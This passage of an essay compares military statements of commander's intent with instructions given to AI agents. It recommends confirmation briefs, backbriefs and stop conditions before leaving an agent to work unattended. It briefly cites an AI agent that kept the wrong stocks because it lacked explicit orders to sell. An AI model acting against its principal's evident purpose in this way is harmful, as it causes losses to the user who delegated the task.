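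That figure is a reason not to rely on a statement of intent alone, but it doesn't show that such statements are useless. Subordinates with only a detailed plan might have done worse. A subordinate at the scene may also make a good decision that the commander didn't have in mind.

Some statements of intent fail because they describe the method instead of the purpose. In a training exercise, one American brigade commander used the statement of intent to tell each unit what to do, so a unit that couldn't carry out its task had no other way to fulfill the intent. Stating only the purpose can also fail. The AI agent that kept the wrong stocks did so because it had no explicit orders to sell.

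Misunderstandings are easiest to fix while both sides can still talk. Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said*, by a former battalion commander in Iraq, recommends two checks. In a confirmation brief, subordinates repeat the mission as they understand it, and in a backbrief, they explain how they plan to carry it out. A user could ask an AI agent for both, and for a list of situations in which it would stop and wait, before leaving it to work overnight.
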